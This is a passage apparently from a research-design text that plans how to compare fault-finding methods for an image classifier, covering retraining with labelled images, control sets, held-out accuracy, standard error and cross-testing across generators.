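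For the retraining stage, each method would contribute the same number of images, labelled by people. The controls would be a set of generated images that the classifier already gets right and a set of new real images. The main measure should be accuracy on real images not used in the search or the training. With 10,000 such images and an accuracy near 90 per cent, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A gain of one point would be detectable, but the experimenters would have to repeat the training several times to distinguish it from the normal variation between runs.

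They should also test each retrained classifier on the faults that the other methods found, using images from a second generator where possible. If training on boundary inputs also corrected the confident errors, the boundary search would have found a weakness that extends beyond its own test cases. If ordinary sampling produced as many confirmed faults and as large a gain in accuracy, a developer who only wanted a better classifier would have little reason to run the boundary search.
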